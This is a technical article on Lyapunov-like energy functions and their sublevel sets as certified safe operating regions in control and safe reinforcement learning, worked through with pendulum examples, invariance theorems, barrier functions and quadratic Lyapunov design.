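# Safe operating regions defined by level sets of Lyapunov-like energy functions

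## Energy functions, level sets and the meaning of "safe"

In control theory, a safe operating region is a set of conditions from which a machine, run by a given controller, will not later reach a dangerous condition. The boundary of such a region is commonly drawn with an energy function, a formula that assigns one number to every condition the machine can be in. The number is zero at the condition where the machine should end up and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes the number fall, it can never exceed its starting value, so the conditions where it is below a chosen limit form a region that the machine cannot leave. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892, in his doctoral thesis *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. He saw that any function that is positive away from the resting point and never rises along the motion can be used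 to prove stability, even if it is not the system's physical energy.

Researchers later also applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial, error and reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) dates the first such work to 2002. The usual notation, with v for the energy function, c for the cap and V(c) for the region, follows *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), which used these regions to keep a learning controller safe during training.

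### States, controllers and the closed loop

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with the chosen action, determines what happens next. A pendulum needs two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum pointing straight down may be at rest or swinging.

The dynamics are the rule that determines how the state changes. In discrete time, the rule is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where u_t is the action, such as the torque of a motor. In continuous time, it gives the rate at which each number in the state changes. A controller (in reinforcement learning, a policy) is a rule π that turns the current state into an action. Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)). The system together with its controller is the closed loop. Without disturbances, the current state of a closed loop alone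 determines all its later states. The resulting path of states is a trajectory.

Safety is a property of the closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety cannot be defined without a controller, and that the existence, size and shape of the safe region all depend on which controller is running. For example, a poor driver may be unable to correct a skid that a good driver can.

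The goal state is where the controller should bring the system and hold it. By convention it is the origin, since the state can always be measured relative to the goal. The constraint set contains the states and actions that the designer or the hardware permits. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit on the state as a quantity that must not go negative. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the quantity is their distance in metres minus 30.

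### The energy of a hanging pendulum

Take a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg at the end of a light rod 1 m long, hanging from a pivot with some friction. Let θ be the angle from straight down and ω the angular speed. The goal state is hanging at rest, with θ = 0 and ω = 0. The dynamics are

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −9.81 sin θ − bω,

where 9.81 is the acceleration of gravity in metres per second squared and b > 0 measures the friction. The pendulum has no motor. But a motor that always applied the torque −bω would give exactly the same equations, so one can read the friction as a very simple controller, a brake.

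Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, his notes for a course at MIT, opens the chapter on Lyapunov analysis with this example. In practice nobody can write down a formula for the pendulum's angle at a given time, and yet its energy settles what happens in the long run without one. The energy is

v(θ, ω) = 0.5 ω² + 9.81 (1 − cos θ).

The first term is the energy of motion and the second the energy of height above the lowest point, both in joules. Tedrake's version omits the constant, so that it bottoms out at −9.81 instead of zero, but a constant makes no difference to how fast the energy changes. That rate comes from differentiating each term and substituting the dynamics:

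dv/dt = ω(−9.81 sin θ − bω) + 9.81 ω sin θ = −bω².

The gravity terms cancel because gravity only converts energy between potential and kinetic. The remaining term, from friction, is never positive, so a pendulum that starts with 3 joules of energy will never have more than 3 joules.

At the end of each swing, ω is zero and energy loss stops for an instant. The pendulum's energy therefore fails the strict decrease condition, which requires v to fall at every step (or dv/dt to be negative) everywhere except at the goal. It still never rises, which is enough to guarantee that it never exceeds its starting value. Proving that the pendulum comes to rest takes a further argument, which Tedrake supplies. Away from its resting positions, the pendulum cannot stay at a turning point, so a moment later it is moving and losing energy again. Until someone has proved that v decreases, it is only a candidate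 Lyapunov function.

### From the energy to a region

Now choose a number c > 0, the threshold. The level set of v at c contains the states where v(x) = c exactly. The sublevel set contains the states where v(x) is at most c:

V(c) = { x : v(x) ≤ c }.

On a plane with the pendulum's angle on one axis and its angular velocity on the other, the level set for moderate c is a closed curve around the origin. The sublevel set is that curve and everything inside it. The pendulum's state would follow one such curve forever if there were no friction, but friction makes it drift inward across them.

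Many papers use "level set" for both the set where v(x) = c and the region where v(x) ≤ c. Berkenkamp and colleagues use it for the region, which they write as V(c). They exclude the origin from V(c) because v is already zero there and cannot decrease. Excluding it is harmless as long as the closed-loop system stays at the origin once it gets there.

The definition also needs a stated domain. The pendulum's energy is zero when it hangs at rest at any multiple of 360 degrees, so over all angles V(c) would be an infinite row of separate ovals. Restricting θ to between −180 and 180 degrees leaves only the oval around 0. c must also stay below 19.62, the energy of a pendulum balanced upright, or the region would include swings that go over the top.

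Suppose the pendulum must not swing past 60 degrees. At rest at 60 degrees it has 9.81 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.905 joules of energy, and any speed at that angle adds to this. A pendulum with less than 4.905 joules is therefore never at 60 degrees, and one with exactly 4.905 can reach the limit only by coming to a stop there. So the region with c = 4.905 satisfies the angle limit. The same threshold bounds the speed. At the bottom of the swing all the energy is kinetic, so 0.5 ω² = 4.905 gives a top speed of about 3.13 radians per second. A pendulum that passes the bottom at 3.5 radians per second has 6.1 joules and lies outside the region, and with negligible friction it would swing out to about 68 degrees.

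Adding a speed limit of 2 radians per second shrinks the safe region. The least energy at which the pendulum can reach that speed is 0.5 × 2² = 2, at the bottom, so c has to come down to 2. The largest angle in the region then falls from 60 degrees to about 37, even though the angle limit has not changed. With light friction this reduction is needed, because a pendulum released from rest at 50 degrees would pass the bottom at about 2.6 radians per second. With heavy friction the region is too cautious, because the brake might hold the speed under 2 all the way down, and v does not depend on the brake's strength.

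### Staying, avoiding and returning

Papers on safe control use the word "safe" in three senses, which coincide often enough to hide the difference.

In one sense of "safe", a closed-loop system is safe on a set if the set is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on flight tests with an F-16 jet, uses this definition, and *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) adopts essentially the same one. Kim points out that without a proof of invariance, a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next. However, forward invariance alone does not restrict which states the set contains. The set of all possible states, including crashes, is forward invariant for any system, which is why Kim also requires every state in a safe set to meet the physical limits.

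In another sense, used by Kushwaha and Biron, a system is safe if it never enters a given unsafe set. Meeting the limits at this moment is a much weaker property. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which is still inside the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but cannot brake in time. Kim works out a similar case exactly. An object heading for a wall at speed s, with a deceleration of at most a, needs a distance of s²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 8 metres, so an object moving at that speed less than 8 metres from the wall is in a permitted state but will hit the wall.

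Papers use the term "safe set" differently. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls the states that meet the limits now the "safe set" and the states that go on meeting them the "feasible set". Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for a set of states that go on meeting the limits. The designer wants a forward invariant part of the constraint set, preferably a large one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the largest such set that any permitted controller could achieve is hard to compute for nonlinear systems with limited actions. This is a good practical reason to settle for a region as simple as V(c).

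In the remaining sense, a state is safe if the system can return from it to the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety this way, using the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. Their example is a self-driving car that has to be able to get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane after trying something new. In their experiment, a weak motor balances a simulated pendulum upright, and the pendulum falls over from any state with no way back, so being able to return is nearly the same as avoiding a fall.

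Staying, avoiding and returning do not generally coincide, as the hanging pendulum shows. Without friction, a pendulum that starts in V(4.905) remains within its 60-degree limit forever but never settles at the bottom, so it stays and avoids but does not return. With friction, a pendulum released from rest at 90 degrees does return to the bottom, even though it started beyond the limit.

Trajectories that start in V(c) stay there if v never increases along trajectories inside it, though the full argument needs some care, particularly in discrete time. If V(c) also lies entirely inside the constraint set, these trajectories never reach a forbidden state, because they cannot leave V(c). If part of V(c) lies outside the constraint set, avoidance is no longer guaranteed, even for trajectories that begin in a permitted state. For example, with a speed limit of 2, a pendulum at rest at 50 degrees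 satisfies the constraints and lies inside V(4.905). When released with light friction, it stays in V(4.905) but exceeds the speed limit on the way down.

Limits on actions need the same check. If a motor provides the braking with b = 0.5, it must supply up to 1.57 newton-metres in V(4.905), where the speed reaches 3.13 radians per second. A motor limited to 1 newton-metre cannot supply the required torque throughout that region, but it can throughout V(2).

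To guarantee that a system returns to its goal state, its energy must decrease as well as stay below a cap. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) sets out the joint requirement that every trajectory starting within the limits should remain within them and converge to the origin. This is not always possible, because from some permitted states the controller may be unable to keep the system within the limits or bring it to the origin. A designer who only needs the system to stay within the limits and avoid unsafe states can instead use a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set. The controller limits how fast h falls so that it never becomes negative. Any energy region v(x) ≤ c supplies a candidate, h(x) = c − v(x), but barrier functions in general do not need a goal state.

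An experiment with a planetary rover gives some evidence that avoiding danger and being able to return are separate requirements in practice too. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the rover explored a 120 by 70 metre map with a hill and a crater. A version that ignored the need to get back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for a way back treated the whole map as reachable, including dangerous ground. The method that enforced both requirements explored over 80 per cent of the area the rover could safely reach.

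### Why learning controllers need such a region

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) observes that a reinforcement learner has to try some actions whose consequences it cannot predict in order to learn about them. A bad choice in a video game means a restart, but on a physical machine it may end the experiment. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note that the standard guarantees for exploration assume the learner can eventually reach any state from any other, whereas most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration was done.

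Good average performance can hide a high risk of eventual failure. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a delivery robot that can take 10 time steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on each trip, or 20 time steps around it. The shorter route looks better for a single trip, but a robot that always takes it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred trips. Many safe-learning methods limit the expected total cost of violations, and Kushwaha and Biron warn that such a limit does not by itself keep any individual trajectory within bounds. In Kim's view, penalties in the reward are no more reliable, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. The guarantee given by a region V(c) applies to every trajectory that starts inside it, even at the start of training, provided that each trial action leaves the system in a state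 from which a controller already known to work can bring it back.

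## Why a state that starts inside stays inside

If the energy falls throughout V(c), a short theorem shows that a state that starts inside V(c) stays inside for all future time. The theorem has a discrete-time form, for controllers that act at fixed intervals, and a continuous-time form. They differ in how much of the region a designer has to test.

### The theorem in discrete time

Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the state one step after x. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the domain X is closed and bounded and that F maps X into itself. They also assume that f and π are Lipschitz continuous, so a change in the current state changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of its size. Their Theorem 1 is then as follows.

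If v(F(x)) < v(x) for every x in V(c), with c > 0, then every trajectory that starts in V(c) stays in V(c) and converges to the origin.

Suppose x₀ is in V(c), so v(x₀) ≤ c. The decrease condition gives v(x₁) < v(x₀) ≤ c for the next state x₁, so x₁ is also in V(c) unless it is the origin, which V(c) excludes. If x₁ is in V(c), the decrease condition applies again, and the same reasoning covers x₂ and every later state. A state that reaches the origin stays there. As x approaches the origin, v(x) approaches zero and v(F(x)) is smaller still, so by continuity v(F(0)) = 0, which means F(0) = 0.

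The state also converges to the origin. The energies v(x₀), v(x₁), v(x₂), … keep falling but cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit L. Suppose L were positive. The whole trajectory would then lie in the band of states with energy between L and c. This band is closed and bounded, and the drop v(x) − v(F(x)) is continuous and positive on it, so the drop has a smallest value γ > 0 there. The energy would therefore fall below L after finitely many steps (at most 401 if c = 5, L = 1 and γ = 0.01), which contradicts L being the limit. So L is zero, and since only the origin has zero energy, the state converges to the origin. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) also use this smallest drop to prove convergence in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*.

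Staying inside V(c) requires much weaker conditions than converging. The argument for staying used continuity only at the origin, to show that a state there remains there, and even the decrease condition is stronger than necessary. V(c) is forward invariant exactly when every state in it has a successor that is also in it. With c = 5, for example, a state's energy could rise from 1 to 4 and the state would still be in V(c).

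Convergence also depends on continuity in the rest of the region. Take states between 0 and 2 with v = x², and let F(x) = x/2 for x up to 1 and F(x) = (1 + x)/2 above 1. The energy falls at every step from every state except 0. But a trajectory that starts at 2 goes to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 instead of 0. This can happen because F is discontinuous at 1, which allows the drop in energy to shrink to zero as the state approaches 1 from above.

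### Continuous time and the test on the boundary

In continuous time, let F(x) be the velocity of the state instead of its successor. The energy then changes at the rate dv/dt = ∇v(x)·F(x), where the gradient ∇v lists the slope of v along each coordinate. Suppose V(c) is closed and bounded and does not touch the edge of the domain, and suppose F is Lipschitz continuous. If dv/dt < 0 everywhere in V(c) except at the origin, then every trajectory that starts in V(c) stays there and converges to the origin.

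To leave the region, a trajectory would have to raise v above c, and because the trajectory is continuous, v would have to equal c first. At the last moment when v equals c before rising above it, dv/dt is negative, so v is below c immediately afterwards. It would then have to equal c again before rising above it, which contradicts this being the last such moment. The convergence proof is the same as before, except that it uses the slowest rate of fall instead of the smallest drop.

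This proof of invariance depends only on states where v(x) = c. How the energy changes deeper inside the region doesn't affect whether the state can get out. Mitio Nagumo proved the general result in the 1940s. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions* that other mathematicians rediscovered it several times, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. For an energy region, Nagumo's condition is that dv/dt ≤ 0 wherever v(x) = c, which is necessary and sufficient for invariance. For sets with corners, the velocity at a boundary state must not point out of the set.

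Consider dx/dt = x(1 − x²) with v = x² and c = 4, so that the region runs from −2 to 2. The velocity is −6 at x = 2 and +6 at x = −2. Both point inwards, so the region is invariant. But the energy v rises when x is between 0 and 1, so a state that starts at 0.5 moves away from the origin and settles at 1. The boundary test therefore shows that the state stays in the region, but not that it returns to the origin.

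The test requires two conditions. One is that the gradient of v must not vanish on the boundary. For example, suppose c = 1 and v = 1 + (x − 1)³ near x = 1. The gradient is zero at x = 1, so dv/dt is also zero there, and a state moving right at constant speed passes the test but still leaves the region. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of their main theorem omitted this condition, although its proof relied on it.

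The other condition is that the dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, so that each state has only one possible future. This condition fails when, for example, dx/dt is 0 for x up to 1 and 2√(x − 1) above it. A state that starts at 1 can stay there forever, but x = 1 + t² also satisfies the equation and leaves immediately. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) relaxes part of this uniqueness assumption but adds a smoothness condition on the barrier function.

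Even when both conditions hold, arbitrarily small noise can destroy the invariance if dv/dt is exactly zero on the boundary, as *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) shows. For example, if a frictionless pendulum starts with exactly 4.905 joules, the slightest push in the direction of motion takes it out of V(4.905).

In discrete time the boundary test fails, because a state can jump over the boundary without landing on it. Let F(x) = 6x(1 − |x|) on the interval from −1 to 1. Both endpoints map to 0, which is inside the interval, so the boundary test passes. But 0.5 maps to 1.5, then to −4.5, then to 94.5. Every state between about 0.21 and 0.79 away from 0 leaves the interval in a single step. *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) notes that Nagumo's theorem does not extend to discrete systems.

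According to *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011), conditions of Nagumo's type are known to suffice for linear discrete-time systems but not for discrete-time systems in general. They suffice in the linear case when the region is bounded and convex because every interior state is a weighted average of two boundary states, and a linear map sends it to the same weighted average of their successors. If both successors are in the region, so is their average, because the region is convex.

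In discrete time, a boundary state that initially moves inward can still leave the region if the time step is too large. Suppose a program simulates dx/dt = x(1 − x²) by adding the velocity times the time step to the current state. From the boundary state x = 2, a step of 0.1 moves the state to 1.4, but a step of 1 moves it to −4, outside the region on the opposite side.

Some machines combine both kinds of motion. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) studies a pendulum that moves continuously until it hits a wall and then changes velocity abruptly. Its invariance conditions cover both the smooth motion and the jumps. For the jumps, checking the edge of the region is again not enough, since an impact may occur deep inside it. Energy makes this check easy in the simplest case. A pendulum that rebounds with 80 per cent of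 its speed keeps 64 per cent of its kinetic energy and all of its potential energy, so the impact cannot take it out of V(c).

### Energy that only fails to rise

The hanging pendulum with friction comes to rest even though it does not meet the strict decrease condition. The general principle behind this is now usually called LaSalle's principle. Nikolai Krasovskii published it in 1959, and Joseph LaSalle published it independently in 1960.

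Suppose a trajectory stays in a closed and bounded set where the energy function v never increases. Let E be the set of states in that set at which v does not change, and let M be the largest subset of E that the system maps exactly onto itself, so a state in M stays in E forever. Then the trajectory approaches M.

Mei and Bullo (2017) give a full proof for discrete time in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*. Since v never rises and has a lower bound on the set, it approaches some limit L. A bounded trajectory must have at least one limit point, a state that it comes arbitrarily close to again and again. By continuity, v equals L at every limit point. The successor of a limit point is also a limit point, so v equals L there too and does not change over that step. All limit points are therefore in E. Mei and Bullo also show that the limit points together form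 an invariant set, so they are in M.

In V(4.905), the pendulum's set E consists of the states with ω = 0. To stay in E, the pendulum must also have zero angular acceleration, so 9.81 sin θ must be zero. Within 60 degrees of the bottom, this happens only at θ = 0, so M contains only the goal state. Every trajectory that starts in V(4.905) therefore converges to rest at the bottom. Without friction, E and M are both the whole region, so the principle proves nothing beyond invariance.

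Sometimes M contains an unwanted state. Mei and Bullo give the example F(x) = εx² + (1 − ε)x, with ε between 0 and 1, which has fixed points at 0 and 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, v = x² decreases along trajectories except at these points. Every trajectory that starts below 1 converges to 0, but one that starts at 1 stays there. If 0 is the goal, V(1) is therefore invariant but not a region of attraction, while any threshold below 1 gives a region of attraction.

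LaSalle's principle does not require v to be positive away from the goal. Bof and colleagues add that it covers systems with a set of resting states.

### Where the argument breaks without its hypotheses

The theorem's assumptions about the shape of V(c) and where the next state lands are easier to overlook than the rest. A region that violates one of these assumptions can look safe on a plot of v.

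**Unbounded regions.** If V(c) is unbounded, the energy can keep falling while the state grows without limit. For example, consider a state (x, y) with energy v = x²/(1 + x²) + 2y². Each step halves y and multiplies x by 0.5 + 1.5m, where m is the smaller of |xy| and 1. At every state except the origin, the energy is positive and the next step lowers it. But from (1, 1) the system goes to (2, 1/2), (4, 1/4), (8, 1/8) and so on. The energy falls from 2.5 to 1.3, 1.07 and 1.02, approaching 1, while x doubles at every step.

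The state never leaves V(2.5), but that region contains the entire x-axis, so invariance alone does little to confine the state. The first term of v stays below 1 however large x becomes, so the regions are bounded only for thresholds below 1. The proof of convergence also fails, because the drop in v need not have a minimum on an unbounded band.

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the problem by using a bounded domain. In *Optimization-Based Safe Stabilizing Feedback with Guaranteed Region of Attraction*, Mestres and Cortés (2022) instead build the requirement into their definition of a control Lyapunov function, which is an energy function that some controller can make decrease. Their definition requires V(c) to be closed and bounded for every positive c. In continuous time, a bounded region also ensures that the trajectory exists for all time, since some unbounded trajectories reach infinity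 in finite time.

If the energy v falls, the next state stays in the same sublevel set of v over the whole space, but it may leave the region where the decrease has been checked. Let v = x² + 0.01y², and suppose a designer has checked the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1. Inside the square, the system sends (x, y) to (0, 3x), and the energy falls from every state except the origin. The state (0.7, 0) goes to (0, 2.1), and its energy drops from 0.49 to about 0.04. But y = 2.1 is outside the square, where the dynamics may be quite different, for example because the system has hit a wall.

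Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the dynamics map X into X. On a real machine that assumption has to be justified, usually by setting the threshold low enough that the region and its successor states stay within the checked box.

Bof and colleagues omit an easily overlooked step in their proof. They define their dynamics as a map from a domain D into the whole space, then consider the states in a ball with energy at most some β. They conclude that the next state is also in this set because the energy falls, but falling energy alone does not show that the next state is still in the ball. Their stability theorem still holds because continuity keeps the next state in the ball when β is small enough, but a designer who wants a large region cannot make β arbitrarily small.

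Mei and Bullo's theorem includes the missing condition by assuming that the trajectory is bounded and remains in the set where v does not rise. They also complain that textbooks neglect discrete time. Hassan Khalil's *Nonlinear Systems*, which Berkenkamp and colleagues cite for Theorem 1, covers discrete time in a few exercises in the edition that Mei and Bullo consulted.

A safe region can consist of several separate pieces. For example, an energy function on a line might be 0 at x = 0, rise to 2 at x = 1 and fall to 0.5 at x = 3. V(1) then consists of one interval around 0 and another around 3. In continuous time the state cannot move from one interval to the other, because it would have to pass through x = 1, where the energy is 2. In discrete time a single step can take it from a point in the interval around 0 with an energy of 0.9 to x = 3, where the energy is 0.5.

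Theorem 1 still holds if the designer has tested the decrease on both intervals and F maps X into itself. If the designer has tested only the interval around the goal, falling energy does not guarantee safety, because the state can still jump to the untested interval. The real machine may also have to cross the gap between the intervals from one sample to the next, and the discrete-time model does not describe that crossing.

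### Does a non-zero gradient keep the region in one piece?

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the gradient of v is non-zero everywhere in X except at the origin, and write that this ensures V(c) is connected for every c > 0. On a bounded domain, that is not true. A counterexample is

v(x, y) = x² + y²(1 − x)³,

on the rectangle with x between −1 and 2 and y between −1.9 and 1.9. The slope in the y direction is 2y(1 − x)³, which is zero only if y = 0 or x = 1. On the line y = 0, the slope in the x direction is 2x, which is zero only at the origin. On the line x = 1 it is 2. So the gradient vanishes nowhere else, and v is positive throughout the rectangle apart from the origin.

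For c = 0.5, the region V(0.5) has three pieces, one around the origin and a small one at each of the corners (2, 1.9) and (2, −1.9), where the energy is 0.39. The line x = 1 separates both corner pieces from the piece around the origin, because the energy on that line is 1 for every y.

The argument for the claim holds when V(c) does not touch the edge of the domain. Each piece of the region then has a lowest-energy state in the interior of the domain. The gradient is zero there, so the state must be the origin, and there can be only one piece. In the counterexample, the corner pieces have their lowest energy on the edge of the rectangle, where the gradient need not be zero. The lowest energy on the edge is 0.39, so every threshold below 0.39 gives a connected region.

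The error does not affect Theorem 1, because the theorem's condition applies to every state in V(c), whatever the shape of that set. It matters for an implementation that searches outwards from the goal and assumes the piece it finds is the whole region.

In the same paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also go too far when they write that the theorem's assumptions imply that v is strictly quasiconvex in the region of attraction, which would rule out a second dip. A closed-loop system that goes to the origin in one step from every state satisfies the decrease condition for any energy function, however many dips the function has.

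In continuous time the gradient assumption is unavoidable, because where ∇v is zero, dv/dt = ∇v·F is also zero and no controller can make the energy fall. Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2025), who design optimisation algorithms as control systems in *Optimization via a Control-Centric Framework*, therefore make it an explicit condition. A discrete-time system doesn't need the assumption because it can jump away from a point where the gradient is zero.

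### One protected set or a whole family

For a barrier function h, Ames and colleagues make the limit on its rate of fall precise. They require that at every state some permitted action gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Setting h = c − v turns this into a condition on the energy:

dv/dt ≤ α(c − v).

At the boundary, where v = c, the right-hand side is zero and the condition is the same as Nagumo's. Inside the region the energy may rise, but the maximum rate falls as the energy approaches c. For example, if a motor drives the pendulum, with c = 4.905 and α(h) = h, it may add up to 3.905 joules per second when the energy is 1 joule, but only 0.105 joules per second when the energy is 4.8 joules.

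A controller that keeps v from rising meets this condition because α(c − v) is never negative inside the region. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise shows that c − v satisfies a barrier inequality for each c > 0. The converse, that a given safe set has a Lyapunov function that supplies a barrier, is harder to show. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves it for systems that are robustly safe, meaning that they stay safe under small disturbances.

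The Lyapunov condition also makes every smaller sublevel set invariant. If the pendulum's energy never rises, a pendulum that starts with 2 joules stays in V(2) as well as V(4.905), and once it drops to 1 joule it can never return to 2. Ames and colleagues consider this overly restrictive, since the task was to protect one set. With a barrier function, a motor could repeatedly swing the pendulum up from 10 degrees to 50 and let it down again, all within the 60-degree limit, whereas a controller bound to the Lyapunov condition could never swing it up.

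In some systems the stricter condition is impossible to meet. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) gives the example dx/dt = νx(1 − x²) + xu, where ν is positive, the action u is between −ν/4 and ν/4, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. At either edge the first term is zero, so the controller can hold the state there with u = 0. Near the middle, even the strongest inward action, u = −ν/4, leaves dx/dt = νx(0.75 − x²), so the state moves outwards when its distance from 0 is between 0 and about 0.87. No permitted controller can bring the state to 0, so no Lyapunov function exists for that goal. But h = 1 − x² is a valid barrier function with α(h) = νh/2.

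Whether a permitted action can satisfy the inequality depends on the choice of α. With α(h) = νh/4, none does when the distance from 0 is between about 0.42 and 0.83, although the set itself is just as easy to protect as before. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is non-zero on its boundary, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α, so requiring the condition does not rule out any such set.

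The extra freedom makes the values of h less informative. Lin and colleagues prove that one can give a barrier function any positive values and any gradients at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid barrier function for the same set. A state with h = 2 is therefore not necessarily safer than one with h = 1. Under the Lyapunov condition, the energy does rank states usefully, because it can never rise above its current value.

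The main argument for the stricter condition is that it helps the system recover from disturbances. Suppose gusts of wind occasionally add 0.2 joules to the pendulum. A motor that only satisfies the barrier condition may keep it at 4.8 joules indefinitely, where a single gust would take it over the limit. A controller that makes the energy fall restores the margin between gusts, so the pendulum is usually far from the boundary when the next one arrives.

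Barrier functions offer some recovery too. Ames and colleagues point out that if the barrier condition also holds outside the set, it drives back a state that noise or a modelling error has pushed out. With α(h) = h, a pendulum 0.5 joules over the threshold would have to be within about 0.18 joules of it one second later. But the barrier condition only requires the state to move back towards the boundary, while the Lyapunov condition brings it all the way to the goal, as long as the energy also falls where the disturbance has put the state.

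A designer can require both the barrier and Lyapunov conditions, but they may conflict. Mestres and Cortés describe a common compromise: the controller always satisfies the barrier condition but may violate the Lyapunov condition at a penalty. The closed loop can then settle at a state other than the goal, and even an arbitrarily large penalty does not guarantee convergence to the goal.

Berkenkamp and colleagues, by contrast, require the energy to fall at every step only under the backup controller, which has to bring the system back after an exploratory action. The exploratory action itself may raise the energy, as long as the system lands at an energy of at most c. The learner therefore has much of the freedom that a barrier function would give it.

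## Choosing the energy function

The invariance theorem assumes that the designer already has a decreasing energy function. Finding one is often the hardest part, and no formula gives one for every nonlinear system. The function v determines the shape of every region the designer could certify, while the threshold c only sets its size. If v is quadratic, every V(c) is the same ellipse at a different scale, and quadrupling c doubles its length and width. If the true region of attraction is long and bent, an ellipse cannot fill it at any threshold.

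Only the level sets of v matter here, and the values of v on them are arbitrary. Replacing v with v² or v/(1 + v) gives the same family of regions with different thresholds, and the energy still decreases wherever it did before.

### Physical energy

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest physical energy as a candidate for mechanical systems. Its formula can usually be found in a textbook and stays accurate far from the goal. Physical energy worked for the hanging pendulum because a pendulum has the least energy when it is at rest at the bottom.

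A pendulum balanced upright has the opposite problem, since it loses height as soon as it leans. Let θ now be the angle from upright, and choose units in which the dynamics are

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = sin θ + u.

Gravity contributes sin θ, which pushes the pendulum further from upright, and the motor contributes u. Take the controller u = −3θ − 2ω. The −3θ acts like a spring that pulls towards upright, and the −2ω acts like friction. The closed loop therefore behaves like a new mechanical system with an energy of its own:

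v = 0.5ω² + 1.5θ² − (1 − cos θ).

The three terms are the kinetic energy, the energy in the imaginary spring, and the gravitational potential energy that the weight loses by leaning. Because 1 − cos θ is never more than 0.5θ², the spring term is larger than the loss of potential energy, and v is positive everywhere except at the goal. Substituting the dynamics gives dv/dt = −2ω².

Like the hanging pendulum's energy, this energy stops falling whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest. In continuous time, LaSalle's principle can still prove convergence, but in discrete time the energy can rise. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 0.5 radians, and a simulation advances the angle and angular velocity by adding each one's rate of change times 0.05 seconds. The angle stays the same, the angular velocity goes from 0 to −0.051, and the energy v rises from 0.2526 to 0.2539. An energy function with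 a term in θω can avoid this, because that term turns negative as soon as the pendulum starts moving back towards upright.

### A quadratic from the linearised system

The simplest functions with such a term are the quadratics v = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. For two state variables, v = aθ² + 2bθω + dω². Not every positive quadratic works. With the same controller, v = θ² + ω² rises at θ = 0.1 and ω = −0.025, where the pendulum is drifting slowly back towards upright. It also rises at similar states arbitrarily close to the goal, so no threshold gives a valid region, even though the controller brings the pendulum upright from every one of those states.

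The Lyapunov equation produces a P that does work. Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the closed loop is approximately dω/dt = θ − 3θ − 2ω = −2θ − 2ω. In matrix form this is dx/dt = Ax with A = [[0, 1], [−2, −2]]. Along this linearised motion, v = xᵀPx changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. The designer picks a matrix Q for which xᵀQx is positive at every state except the origin, demands that v fall at the rate xᵀQx, and solves

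AᵀP + PA = −Q.

With Q = I, the identity matrix, the required rate is −θ² − ω². Matching the coefficients gives three equations: −4b = −1, 2b − 4d = −1 and a − 2b − 2d = 0. Their solution is b = 0.25, d = 0.375 and a = 1.25, so

P = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.375]],  v = 1.25θ² + 0.5θω + 0.375ω².

Under the energy function v, a pendulum leaning by 0.5 radians and falling outwards at 0.5 radians per second has an energy of 0.53, while one moving back at the same speed has an energy of only 0.28. The 0.05-second step that raised the mechanical energy lowers v from 0.3125 to 0.3007.

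The real pendulum has sin θ where the linearised one has θ, which adds a term to the rate:

dv/dt = −θ² − ω² − (0.5θ + 0.75ω)(θ − sin θ).

Near upright, θ − sin θ is about θ³/6, so the extra term is much smaller than the others. For this pendulum, the sum is also negative at every other state, so the motor's maximum torque or a limit on the angle will determine the threshold, rather than the linear approximation. In most nonlinear systems, the linear approximation can restrict the threshold too.

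The designer can change the ellipse by changing Q. Suppose the pendulum must stay within 0.5 radians of upright. With Q = I, the largest ellipse that fits within this limit reaches a maximum speed of 0.91 radians per second. Weighting the angle ten times as heavily in Q raises that maximum to 1.15, and weighting the speed ten times as heavily lowers it to 0.74.

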